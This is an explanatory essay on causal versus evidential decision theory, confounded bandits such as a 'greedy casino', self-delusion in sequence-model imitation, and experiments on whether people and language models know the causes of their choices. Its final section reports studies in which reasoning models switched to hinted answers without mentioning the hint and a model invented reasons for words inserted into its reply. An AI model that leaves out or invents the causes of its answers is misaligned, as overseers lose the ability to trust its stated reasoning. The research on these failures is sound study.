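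CDT can avoid this mistake with the right causal graph, because the opponent's move is an effect of the agent's move. This solution does not work when a predictor moves first. CDT then assigns each act a chance of winning that the agent's own results will never match, however often it randomises.

A bookmaker could exploit this difference. Suppose Death foresees even random choices, and a CDT agent thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving. When it chooses a city, it can also pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. It accepts because the bet seems worth 0.5 more than it costs. Once it has acted, it is sure that Death is waiting, so it sells the bet for 0.5, which guarantees a loss of 0.5. A critic of this argument pointed out that adding bets can change which act is best, so this exploitation may not work in every case where the two values differ.

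These arguments apply only to acts that the agent keeps taking. If it never takes an act, no experience can correct its prediction about that act, and no bookmaker can profit from the error. Positivity places the same limit on learning from records.

### Agents inside their environment

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to sequences of decisions by an agent that is part of its environment. The environment has a hidden state, s, which contains facts about the agent that the agent can't observe, and which can influence every action and observation. In the paper's main medical example, s is whether the agent has a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats.

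Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the observation that follows. The two theories predict e as follows:

causal: Σ_s P(s | h) P(e | s, h, a)

action-evidential: Σ_s P(s | h, a) P(e | s, h, a).

The only difference is whether the next action counts as evidence about s. The predictions are the same if the action gives no information about s beyond the history, for example when only one hidden state is possible.

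EDT has a second version for sequences of actions, which Everitt and colleagues call *policy-evidential*. It conditions on the agent's whole future policy, including what the agent would do in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one version, because intervening on later actions gives no evidence about the present.

To see how the three differ, suppose that half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers their utility by 10. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 3. Agents who skip the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it adds 1. Infected agents seek out places with cats, so 80% of them meet a kitten, compared with 20% of healthy agents. Among agents who meet a kitten, 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy pet it.

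| | Value of skipping the doctor | Sees the doctor? | Would pet a kitten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −4.5 | yes | yes |
| Action-evidential | −3.5 | yes | no |
| Policy-evidential | −2.7 | no | no |

The causal agent expects to lose 5 on average from the parasite and gain 0.5 from petting. The action-evidential agent plans not to pet a kitten, because petting would be a sign of the parasite, and it uses in advance the lower probability of having the parasite that it would assign after leaving the kitten alone. For the policy-evidential agent, just planning not to pet a kitten lowers that probability from 50% to 27%, so it no longer considers the doctor worth the fee. But the plan doesn't cure anyone, and if everyone skipped the doctor and left kittens alone, they would lose 5 on average. Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern of choices in their own version.

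Their variants of Newcomb's problem show what happens when an agent can change what it knows. In one, the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. Once it has seen the hidden state, all three theories recommend taking both boxes. Both evidential agents refuse to look, even for free, because looking would lead them to take both boxes, and they expect to find the million only if they take one. The causal agent is indifferent to looking, since it will take both boxes anyway.

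In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. The fine makes taking one box the better act, so the predictor will expect it to take one box and put the million in that box. The evidential agents don't need the contract, because they would take one box without it.

All three theories, including CDT, count past actions as evidence about the hidden state, so an agent can learn about itself from its own history. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% chance of having the parasite and everyone meets kittens equally often. At the first meeting, its probability of infection is 80% if it pets the kitten and 20% if it doesn't. If it has already petted five kittens, these probabilities are 99.98% and 99.6% at the sixth meeting. The difference is too small to outweigh the pleasure of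 petting, so EDT also recommends petting. But the agent can learn this much from its five earlier choices only if it made them in the same way as the people in the statistics made theirs. An agent that had avoided kittens because EDT recommended it would have learned much less about its health.

A causal agent's choices also depend on how its designers model the environment. They can replace a model that has several hidden states with one that has a single hidden state and treats the remaining uncertainty as chance in the environment. Both models give the same probabilities for everything the agent can observe. After the change, both evidential theories recommend the same actions as before, but CDT now recommends the same actions as action-evidential theory, even where the two previously differed. The agent can't tell from its records which model is right, and Everitt and colleagues say that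 which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state is, in general, an open question.

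## Simulations of agents whose actions have hidden causes

Researchers can build a hidden cause into a simulated environment, so they know the interventional value of every action and can check whether a learner finds it. They can also check whether finding it is enough, and in one well-known example it is not.

### The greedy casino

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl described a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has noticed that whether a gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking together determine which machine the gambler goes for. The gamblers don't know this. The machines detect both conditions and adjust their chances of paying out.

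| | M1 pays out | M2 pays out | Gambler goes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 10% | 50% | M1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | M2 |
| Drunk, no blinking | 40% | 20% | M2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | M1 |

The four situations are equally common. People who play M1 are in the first or the last, so they win 15% of the time, and people who play M2 also win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors send randomly chosen gamblers to randomly chosen machines. Each machine then pays out at its average rate over all four situations, which is exactly 30%, so the casino passes the inspection.

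Choosing between the machines is a *bandit problem*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, or "arms", and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Standard bandit algorithms try all the arms and gradually favour the one with the best average. Since the algorithm picks the machine, its averages approach the interventional values, which are 30% for both machines. It therefore does no better than choosing at random, however long it plays. Watching other gamblers would not help either, because the observed average is 15% for both.

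But a gambler who always switched from the machine they were about to play to the other one would win 45% of the time. Seeing both hidden factors would not improve on this, because in this casino the other machine always pays more.

### Treating an intention as an observation

The remedy is to treat the agent's intended action as an observation. Let i be the machine the agent is about to play. The agent compares the two machines using E[R | i, do(a)], the expected reward of setting the action to a in cases where the agent was about to choose i, instead of E[R | do(a)].

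| | Play M1 | Play M2 |
|---|---|---|
| About to play M1 | 15% | 45% |
| About to play M2 | 45% | 15% |

In each round, the agent

1. lets its usual way of choosing run until it has settled on a machine;
2. stops before acting and records that machine as i;
3. picks a machine using its estimates for that i, sometimes trying one that looks worse;
4. plays, and uses the result to update its estimate for that pair of intention and action.

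It doesn't have to learn all four numbers by trial and error. Following an intention changes nothing, so E[R | i, do(i)] is just the 15% that ordinary gamblers win. The inspectors' result then gives the rest. Half the people they sent to M2 had been about to play M1, and the other half had been about to play M2 anyway. If v is the unknown win rate of the first half,

30% = 0.5 × v + 0.5 × 15%,

so v = 45%. With three or more machines, there are more unknowns than equations, and the agent has to find out by going against its intentions.

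The 2015 paper tested this with *Thompson sampling*, a standard bandit algorithm that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The measure was *regret*, the expected number of wins lost compared with an agent that sees both hidden factors. In a second casino, conditioning favours M1 (40% against 15%) and intervening favours M2 (37.5% against 35%). The best policy is again always to switch, which wins 45% of the time. The table gives the regret after 1,000 plays, averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

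| Version of the algorithm | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the intention | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Observes the intention | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also starts from ordinary gamblers' win rates | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The first figure is the expected result of losing 15 percentage points on each of 1,000 plays. The third version also tended to choose whichever machine currently looked better, so the extra data isn't the only reason it did better than the second.

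In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses the agent's intention is never worse than the best one that ignores it. The two policies are equally good if no hidden cause influences both the intended action and the reward, because the intention then carries no useful information. Bareinboim and colleagues also give an algorithm whose average regret per play shrinks towards zero. An agent that ignores its intention can forever average half a win less per play than the best policy, for instance if the intended machine never pays and the other always does.

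The method assumes that the process producing the agent's intentions stays the same however often the agent overrides them. A gambler who has learned to switch every time might start to anticipate the switch, and their intention would then reveal less about the drink and the lights. Bareinboim and colleagues allow for changes of mind by counting only the last choice before acting as the intention. This is easier to apply when the intention is someone else's. In one of their examples, a program that manages a shop's stock is also given the order the manager was about to place, which may reflect things the program cannot observe.

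An agent also needs access to its real intention, and asking it to describe that intention may not provide this access. Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found almost no correlation (0.04) between language models' direct predictions of their behaviour and what they did.

### Intentions compared with tickles

Conditioning on an intention blocks the path from the hidden causes to the act, as conditioning on the craving does in the tickle defence. This requires less self-knowledge than Eells's argument, since gamblers only have to notice which machine they are about to play, not why.

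But the gamblers may then choose a different machine from the one they intended, and knowing their intention helps them choose because the better machine depends on it. Knowing about the craving only stopped EDT from recommending the wrong act, since smoking was better with or without the craving.

Overriding also ensures that the conditional values are defined. If everyone who intends to play M1 plays it, there are no data on what M2 would have paid them, and positivity fails. When an agent sometimes overrides its intention at random, it plays both machines after each intention. It then observes everything that influences its final choice, apart from harmless randomness, so conditioning and intervening both give 15% for following the intention and 45% for switching.

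Neither machine is ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, because whichever one the gambler has decided on, the other pays three times as often. Jeffrey's rule would therefore select neither. Under the casino method, the gambler treats the first decision as evidence and makes a second one.

### The prize and the frog

A learner can confuse conditioning with intervening even if no hidden cause influences its own choices. This happens when it learns from someone whose choices had a hidden cause and then treats its own actions as if that person had chosen them.

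*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A *sequence model* is a program, such as a language model, that predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. In the example, a sequence model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew.

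Every box in the records contained the prize. As a prediction about the expert, "whichever box is opened will contain the prize" is therefore correct. Now suppose the model takes the expert's place. It has no idea where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random, say box 1. It adds this choice to the sequence and predicts what comes next. With θ for the prize's location, conditioning gives

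P(prize | box 1) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, box 1) P(θ | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1,

while intervening gives

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, box 1) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The model generates a guess and then assigns probability 1 to that guess being right. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The model could not have executed the expert's policy, because that policy used information unavailable to the model.

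If the model sees the prize's location before choosing, conditioning and intervening give the same value. When the prize is in box 1, opening box 1 has a value of 1 either way. Opening box 2 would have an interventional value of 0, but the expert's records contain no example of this, so a model would have to get that value from another source.

The records alone can't show which calculation is right. Ortega and colleagues note that if opening a box caused the prize to be in it, the records would look the same, and intervening would also give 1.

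### Why clues help

Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little in many practical tasks, because the observations often contain enough information to identify the task. Adding a clue to the box example makes this more precise. Suppose a sign points to the correct box with probability q, and the model needs the sign but the expert doesn't. When the sign points to box 1, the interventional values are q for box 1 and 1 − q for box 2. The conditional value is 1 for both, since the expert never opens the wrong box.

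| Accuracy of the sign | Gap for the box it points to | Gap for the other box | How often an imitator opens the other box | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 | undefined | never | 0 |

The average gap shrinks for a model that imitates the expert by choosing each box as often as it predicts the expert would. But the gap for the unlikely box grows, because when an expert goes against the sign, that is strong evidence the sign is wrong. Even when the sign is 99% accurate, both boxes have a conditional value of 1, so a program that picks the box with the higher conditional value has no basis for choosing between them. Rich observations therefore help an imitator more than a program that ranks actions by their estimated value.

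### Learners that repeat their mistakes

Ortega and colleagues used a five-armed bandit to test whether bad results correct the delusion over many rounds. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of the expert then plays 20 rounds without being given the identity of the best arm.

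In three runs, the model conditioned on its own past pulls. In one of them, it pulled the same wrong arm in each of the last 18 rounds. In another, it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its past pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

Bayes' rule explains why failure doesn't correct the model. Suppose the model pulls arm 3, which is not the best arm, and gets no reward. The expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm as if any other given arm were (0.6/0.1), and the model treats its own pull as if the expert had made it. The missing reward is only a third as likely if arm 3 is the best (0.25/0.75). Together, these factors double the odds that arm 3 is the best, so the model becomes more confident in it despite the failure. If the model treats the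 pull as an intervention, the pull gives no evidence about which arm is best, and the missing reward reduces the odds to a third of their previous value.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar bandit for 2,000 steps and 100 trials at each of many settings, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. They compared learners that treated their own past actions as interventions with learners that treated them as the expert's. Those that treated them as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The others matched the expert at some settings, but at other settings they picked an arm at random and repeated it forever, which is right one time in five. A slight change in either error rate could determine whether these learners succeeded or failed.

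Comparing the evidence from the pulls with the evidence from the feedback explains the sharp boundary. With Ortega and colleagues' expert, 20 pulls of a wrong arm multiply its odds by 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. If the feedback is wrong 25% of the time, it is typically negative 15 times and positive 5 times, which divides the odds by only 3¹⁰, about 59,000, so the learner grows ever surer of the wrong arm. If the feedback is wrong 5% of the time, it is typically negative 19 times and positive once, which divides the odds by 19¹⁸, about 10²³, so the learner gives the arm up. The two effects are equal when roughly 10% of the feedback is wrong.

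Swamy and colleagues also found that learners trained only on the expert's records did worse in simulated control tasks when they could see the history. A learner needs the history to work out what it cannot observe, but the history also contains its own actions. Other researchers had already noticed driving programs that repeated their last steering or braking action.

To avoid this, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model by *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts what the expert would do and then takes its own action. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done at that point, and training moves the model's prediction towards this answer. The model thus learns from histories that contain its own uninformed actions, which are not evidence about the task. This requires an expert during training. Stored demonstrations are generally not enough, because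 once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed.

More recent work keeps the same remedy but allows for more complicated hidden causes. Swamy and colleagues assumed that the hidden fact stays fixed throughout an episode and that the expert knows it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) allows hidden factors to change during an episode and separates those the expert sees from those the expert doesn't. For example, an expert driver might see a patch of ice that the learner can't, while gusts of wind that neither can see disturb the steering. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also allows for an expert with only partial knowledge of the hidden factors, and says that learning an interventional policy resolves the delusion.

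A version of the same problem arises in language models, because their own earlier sentences become part of the text they continue. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions. Otherwise it may treat something it made up as evidence, as if a person who knew the facts had written it. Adding the model's output to its training data would reinforce the error. They support this with a derivation and an imagined conversation, but report no experiment on language models.

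### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* reports 2021 experiments that varied how a demonstrator used information hidden from the learner. A light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens a door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind learner should press A, which works 60% of the time, rather than B, which works 40%.

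Suppose the learner watches someone who sees the colours and presses A on 90% of red lights and 40% of green ones. The door opens on 77% of that person's presses of A and 80% of their presses of B, so conditioning favours B, the wrong button. The learner can still use these records to bound the interventional value of A between 54% and 84%. If it then tries each button ten times and each works five times, it can raise its estimate for A from 50% to the lower bound of 54% and choose correctly.

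The experiments used six demonstrators. For five of them, the rates at which the door opens after each button are as follows:

| Demonstrator | Door opens when A is seen | Door opens when B is seen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 40% |
| Halfway between random and perfect | 82% | 67% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Succeeds only with A | 55% | 0% |

The sixth always succeeded with B but only sometimes with A. One learner used only its own trials. A second pooled its trials with the demonstrator's records and treated all the button presses as its own. A third fitted one model with a hidden variable to both sets of data, letting the variable influence the demonstrator's presses but not the learner's.

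With up to 512 observed presses and up to 512 of the learner's own, the third learner matched or beat the other two in most conditions, except with the random demonstrator, where pooling was sometimes slightly better because there was no confounding to correct. Pooling also worked well with the demonstrator who succeeded only with A, since the values it learned were wrong but still favoured the right button. With the demonstrator who always succeeded with B, pooling led the learner to the wrong button.

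The same pattern appeared in a longer task with two doors, one hiding a treasure (reward 10) and the other a tiger (reward −100). The agent can listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. When the demonstrator never opened the tiger's door, the pooled records contained no losses from the tiger, and the learner opened doors too readily.

### Atari games with part of the screen hidden

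In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) used twelve Atari games instead of toy problems, and hid parts of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. In Pong, for instance, the learner couldn't see the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better to the learner than they were.

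Their method, Causal-DQN, modifies a standard program called a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. When the demonstrator takes an action, the method updates that action's value in the usual way. For every other action, it assumes the worst possible reward and the worst next state. For a single decision, this gives

P(a | x) E[R | x, a] + (1 − P(a | x)) × (lowest possible reward),

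which is the lower end of the range that confounded records allow without any assumption about the hidden causes. In the door example, it gives 0.54 for A and 0.24 for B, so it picks the right button even though conditioning picks the wrong one.

Li and colleagues tested each program on the masked screens after a million steps of training. In the table, 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the demonstrator's average score.

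| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN trained on the demonstrator's play | 0.10 |
| The same, with a memory | 0.09 |
| DQN trained on its own play | 0.13 |
| Causal-DQN, trained on the demonstrator's play | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the other programs in all twelve games and the demonstrator in seven. This is the most striking result for a causal method here, but it doesn't show that confounding caused the other programs to fail. The DQN that learned from its own play had no hidden common cause in its data, and it did almost as badly as the others. Li and colleagues report that this DQN usually began to improve only after three million steps. A clearer test would also train a standard DQN on the demonstrator's play with the whole screen visible. If it still failed, something other than the masking would have to be the cause.

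Causal-DQN's caution may also help because a standard DQN can overrate actions that are rare in the records, and assuming the worst about them prevents this whether or not there is confounding. The formula also favours actions that the demonstrator chose often, so the program partly imitates the demonstrator. That works well with an expert at Pong, but it can mislead. If the person at the door had pressed A on only half of the red lights and B on 90% of the green ones, the lower bounds would be 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B, and the method would choose B. The main comparison does not include a program that only copied the demonstrator, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from imitation.

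Li and colleagues suggest that hidden influences on people's judgements, such as emotions and cultural background, could similarly distort the training of language models from human feedback, but their experiments don't test this.

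## Experiments on whether people and language models know the causes of their choices

In a simulation, the programmer decides what an agent can observe about itself. Experiments are needed to find out what people and language models can observe about themselves. The tickle defence depends on the answer because Eells assumes that agents know the beliefs and desires that motivate them.

### Cold water and healthy hearts

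*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports the experiment closest to a medical Newcomb problem. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could stand it. The researchers then told them an invented story that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with a long and healthy life. Half of the students heard that people with the healthy type tolerate cold better after exercise, and the other half heard that they tolerate it worse. The students then exercised and put their arms in the water again.

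Staying in the water longer does not improve anyone's heart, so an agent that intervenes on the act has no reason to change how long it stays. But the students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction they had been told was healthy.

According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), 29 of the 38 students denied having done this on purpose and 9 admitted it. About 60% of those who denied it (about 17 people) believed that they had the healthy heart, compared with 20% of those who admitted it (about 2 people). If 9 of the 38 students were picked at random, 2 or fewer of them would hold this belief about 6% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not strong evidence.

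The tickle defence would predict this difference. Students who know that they kept their arm in the water to get a good result can't treat the extra seconds as a sign of a healthy heart. Tversky drew a similar conclusion. The Stanford University News Service quotes him as saying that denying the attempt to oneself is "an essential step" towards inferring that one is healthier. The students who denied trying seem to have lacked the self-knowledge that Eells's argument requires, and they did what EDT recommends to an agent without that self-knowledge.

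Some of these participants may have lied to the researchers. Their greater confidence that their hearts were healthy counts against this, but they could have exaggerated that confidence too.

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment resembles the prisoners' dilemma. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide the margin of victory in an election. Under the first theory, students could see their own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Under the second, their vote was not a sign of the result. A single vote had the same effect under both theories, but students given the first were more likely to say they would vote. The experiment measured intentions and did not test whether the students knew what had influenced them.

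### What the students who denied it knew

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of these students consciously believed they had not tried to change their tolerance, but unconsciously believed they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that the unconscious belief is unnecessary. A student who wants a healthy heart, and thinks a longer time would be a sign of one, can be moved to stay in longer without believing at any level that this is happening. Mele compares this to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but believes she only wants to be a lawyer.

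Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that whatever changes the student's tolerance has to register the difference between the natural time and the altered one. They model a person as two cooperating parts. One part chooses the action, and the other learns about the person by interpreting that action. Let θ be a trait that the person cares about but can't detect by introspection, and let θ° be its actual value. The value of an action x is

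V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ_θ v(θ) P(θ | x).

Here u is the ordinary value of the action, v(θ) is how good it would be to learn that one has trait θ, and λ is the weight the person gives to such news. The actual trait influences the choice through u, but the interpreting part has access only to x. Demski's robots are divided in a similar way.

Suppose that a healthy heart is worth 10 as news and an unhealthy one 0, that λ is 1, and that the discomfort of staying in the water for ten more seconds is worth −2. If the student thinks that staying raises the probability of a healthy heart from 50% to 80%, the expected value of the news rises by 3 and staying is worthwhile. If the student realises that anyone who had heard the story would stay longer, staying leaves the probability at 50%.

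Knowing one's motive doesn't always remove the incentive to produce good news. If almost everyone stays longer, getting out early might lower the probability to 20%. Staying is then worth 5 − 2 = 3 and getting out is worth 2, so the student stays in discomfort and learns nothing. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec likewise find that people who are fully aware of what they are doing may still be compelled to make self-deceptive statements that don't affect what they believe.

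The two accounts differ on whether the student's mind contains any information about the motive, and we can't tell which is right from a denial. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a patient who, after a stroke, seemed unaware of things on the left. When a target appeared on the left, he denied seeing one as quickly as he detected targets on the right, and much faster than he responded when there was no target. He had apparently noticed the target and stopped searching, even though he said it wasn't there.

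### Choices as interventions

In other experiments, people reasoned about their choices much as CDT recommends. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments. In the first two, participants' choices followed the causal structure of the situation they read about rather than the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choosing an action much like having it set by an intervention.

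Saito and Shimazaki (2010), in *Causal reasoning in decision making*, tested this theory using an action and an outcome that shared a common cause. They asked participants to estimate probabilities given a deliberate choice, an intervention, or an observation. The estimates for choices again resembled those for interventions, but they did not change when the researchers varied the base rate.

Ignoring the base rate of a common cause is a mistake under intervention too, so people can get the causal structure right and still misjudge the value of an intervention. In the smoking town, forcing everyone to smoke gives a cancer rate of 30% if half of the people carry the gene, but 42% if 80% do. The mistake doesn't affect the choice there, because it changes the value of smoking and abstaining equally. It would affect the choice in Sobel's cinema, where the decision to get up depends on how likely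 there is to be any popcorn.

Treating a choice as an intervention is also different from knowing its causes. The gamblers in the greedy casino might believe they choose their machines completely freely and expect to win at the rate the inspectors found, but they would win only half as often.

*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) suggests that people treat their own behaviour as a sign when it is unclear how much of it was deliberate. This may explain why the students in the cold water did so, since it is harder to tell how much of the time spent in cold water is up to oneself than whether one ticked a box on a form deliberately. In four experiments, participants tracked dots on a screen and could take their speed as a sign of a trait. Self-deception appeared only when the feedback on their performance was vague. If exact figures are enough to prevent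 the mistake, people may be able to recognise their own influence on an action when the evidence is clear.

Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, propose that people divide their belief between two explanations of an action, that they chose it freely and that something outside their control produced it. They can then shift the weights to suit themselves. Suppose staying in the water would indicate an 80% chance of a healthy heart if it were involuntary, and 50% if it were deliberate. Someone who gives the two explanations equal weight arrives at 65%, and someone who gives the deliberate one 10% arrives at 77%.

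In the first experiment, women changed how much pain they tolerated when their tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be. Their ratings of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. These ratings are more informative than a yes-or-no denial because they suggest that the women misjudged their effort, which they would need to know to discount their tolerance as evidence about their skin.

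### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The cold-water students had a motive for not knowing what they were doing, but people also give mistaken reasons when they have little to gain. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

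Participants noticed the switch at the time in 13% of these trials, or at most 26% counting those who said later that they had suspected something. Many of the others readily explained the choice, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so those features can't have been the reason for their original choice.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) reports the same effect, known as *choice blindness*, outside the laboratory. The researchers asked 180 supermarket customers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples before the customers tasted their supposed choice again and explained it. The customers detected no more than a third of the switches. Because this was a follow-up by the same research group, it extends the result to new materials but isn't an independent replication.

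Choice blindness shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone knows the real cause of their choice. The tickle defence requires them to know the cause only before they act, and choice blindness is weaker evidence about that. Someone may have known that they liked a face for its smile, then lost track of this once they were holding a different photograph.

### What language models report

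Researchers can test a language model's reports more directly, because they can run it on the same question with and without a suspected influence. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using models that write out their reasoning before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When it switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are from early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

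The hint was in the text the model received, so the model's written reasoning left out information that was available to the model and had changed its answer.

Models can do better when the influence is a stable preference. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained two OpenAI models on choices between things like apartments and loans. These choices followed randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light mattered compared with quiet. The training data did not include the weights, but the models could still report them with some accuracy. Further training on such reports made the models' reports more accurate, even for preferences it had not covered. This ability is close to what Eells requires, since the weights correspond to the agent's desires.

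*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes a test that resembles choice-blindness experiments. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's reply, as if the model had produced it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the internal activity pattern for that word to the model's earlier processing, the model more often accepted the word as intended and could make up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text. Lindsey describes such introspective abilities as unreliable and dependent on context.

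These results are compatible with Blandfort's finding that models predicted their own behaviour poorly. A model may have some access to a preference or an internal state and still be unable to predict how it will act in a new situation.

### When an unknown cause changes the values

The two things that matter for a learner that works from records are whether the records include the cause of the agent's choice and whether that cause affects the outcome. The agent's explanation of its choice can be wrong without changing either.

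Suppose a shopping program recommends one of two laptops, A and B. 80% of the time it recommends whichever is listed first, but it always gives battery life as the reason. Half of the customers live near A's warehouse. Of these, 90% would be satisfied with A, compared with 50% of the others.

| How the site orders the list | Satisfied when one sees the program recommend A | Satisfied when one sets the recommendation to A |
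|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 70% |
| A first for customers near its warehouse, order not recorded | 82% | 70% |
| The same, order recorded: A first | 90% | 90% |
| The same, order recorded: A second | 50% | 50% |

The program's explanation is equally false in every row, but conditioning gives the wrong value only in the second, where the order of the list is missing from the records and is related to satisfaction. In the first row, the order is a harmless unobserved cause, like the seed of a random number generator. In the last two, the learner can condition on the order, whatever the program reports.

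The tickle defence is more demanding, because the agent itself must have the information when it chooses. Even so, failing to notice a motive doesn't always make the two values really differ. In the cold-water experiment, a wish for good news was presumably about as common among students with healthy hearts as among the rest. To the extent that this wish made students stay in longer, the extra time was no sign of a healthy heart among those who had heard the story. The students would have seen this if they had conditioned on accurate statistics about that group, but they relied on statistics about people who had no reason to change how long they stayed in the water.
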